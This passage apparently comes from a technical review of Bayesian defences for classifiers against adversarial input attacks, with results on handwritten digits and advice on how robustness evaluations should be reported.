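The spam filter needs a model of how often each combination of words occurs, which many classifiers don't have. Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Classifiers from Attacks*, instead sample possible original inputs using approximate Bayesian computation, which simulates attacks on possible originals and keeps those whose altered versions resemble the input received. The defender can then average the classifier's predictions over these originals. For large problems, the paper proposes a second method that moves the computation into training.

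### Building the attacker into a Bayesian network

Arce and colleagues describe the attacker by an "adversarial channel", a distribution p(x′ | x, θ) that gives the probability of each altered input x′ for an original input x and model parameters θ. The channel can depend on θ because the attacker may know the model.

Their first defence works when an input arrives. It infers what the original might have been:

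p(x | x′, θ) ∝ p(x′ | x, θ) p(x)

The defender uses the training inputs as the possible originals and weights each one's prediction in proportion to the probability that the attacker would have turned it into x′. The "online" version also gives more weight to posterior draws that explain x′ well. Both versions need a formula for the channel, but when an attack takes many gradient steps, the defender can usually only simulate altered inputs.

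The second defence changes the posterior during training. It replaces each record's likelihood with its average over possible attacks:

p(θ | D) ∝ p(θ) Π E[p(yᵢ | xᵢ′, θ)]

The expectation is over altered inputs xᵢ′ drawn from the channel. Ordinary adversarial training is the special case where the channel always gives the worst input, the prior is flat, and the defender keeps only the most probable parameters.

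The table gives results on handwritten digits for an L2 budget of 2, from the version of the paper revised in June 2026. The log loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct digit, so lower is better. A model that gave every digit a probability of 10% would score 2.30.

| Defence | Accuracy, no attack (%) | Accuracy, 50-step attack (%) | Log loss, no attack | Log loss, 50-step attack |
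|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 6 | 0.12 | 16.3 |
| Adversarial training, one-step attacks | 87 | 14 | 2.82 | 14.9 |
| One-step attacks with added noise | 96 | 67 | 0.37 | 3.6 |
| Several kinds of attack | 97 | 70 | 0.22 | 2.9 |
| Attacks from a second neural network | 96 | 60 | 0.38 | 4.6 |
| Inferring the original input (online) | 89 | 81 | 3.46 | 4.1 |

Arce and colleagues credit the improvement over adversarial training to modelling uncertainty about the attack. Adding noise to the one-step attacks did raise accuracy under attack from 14% to 67%. But a fairer test would compare these defences with adversarial training on many-step attacks, which is a much stronger baseline.

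The defences protect the predicted digit better than its probability. Under attack, every defence had a worse log loss than assigning each digit a probability of 10%. That matters to a defender who chose a Bayesian model for its uncertainty estimates.

The best defence also depends on how common attacks are. Inferring the original input gives the highest accuracy under attack, but training on several kinds of attack gives higher overall accuracy unless attackers alter more than about 42% of inputs. The 81% for inferring the original input could also be too high. If the attack's gradient didn't pass through the inference step, the attack targeted a different model from the one in use.

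Arce and colleagues base their attack channels on an attacker who knows the model, and test against white-box attacks. Their results give some idea of what happens when the defender expects the wrong method. The network trained on noisy one-step attacks scored 81% against a one-step attack but 67% against 50 steps. The network trained on attacks from a second neural network, without assuming a particular method, still scored 60% against the 50-step gradient attack. Testing with a gray-box attacker, or with a larger budget than the defender expected, would show more about how a wrong assumption affects the defense.

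### What an evaluation should report

Evaluators should report whether the attacker knew, guessed or estimated each part of the model: the inputs, likelihood, prior, training data, posterior, inference method and, for attacks on decisions, utility function. If the attacker used substitute data, they should also report the number of records, since an attack on uncertainty can fail just because the surrogate had too many.

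Researchers should also report how they averaged over the posterior, including the inference method, the number of draws at each step, and whether the attack used new draws or a stored set. If the gradient is a product or ratio of averages, they should explain how they dealt with the bias, because a biased search can stop short of its target and make the model look robust.

Researchers should report white-box and gray-box results together, using the same budgets and the defender's actual model. The difference between them estimates how much protection secrecy gives, provided both searches work well. Researchers should repeat the gray-box attack with several surrogates, since real attackers will make different guesses, and include random noise and unaltered inputs for comparison. In their work on evasion, Arce and colleagues plot results over a range of budgets, which is more useful than a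 result at one budget because nobody knows a real attacker's limit.

A defence that models the attacker needs two further tests. One should use an attacker who behaves differently from what the defence assumes, including one who alters nothing. The other should use an attacker who knows about the defence and designs the attack against it.
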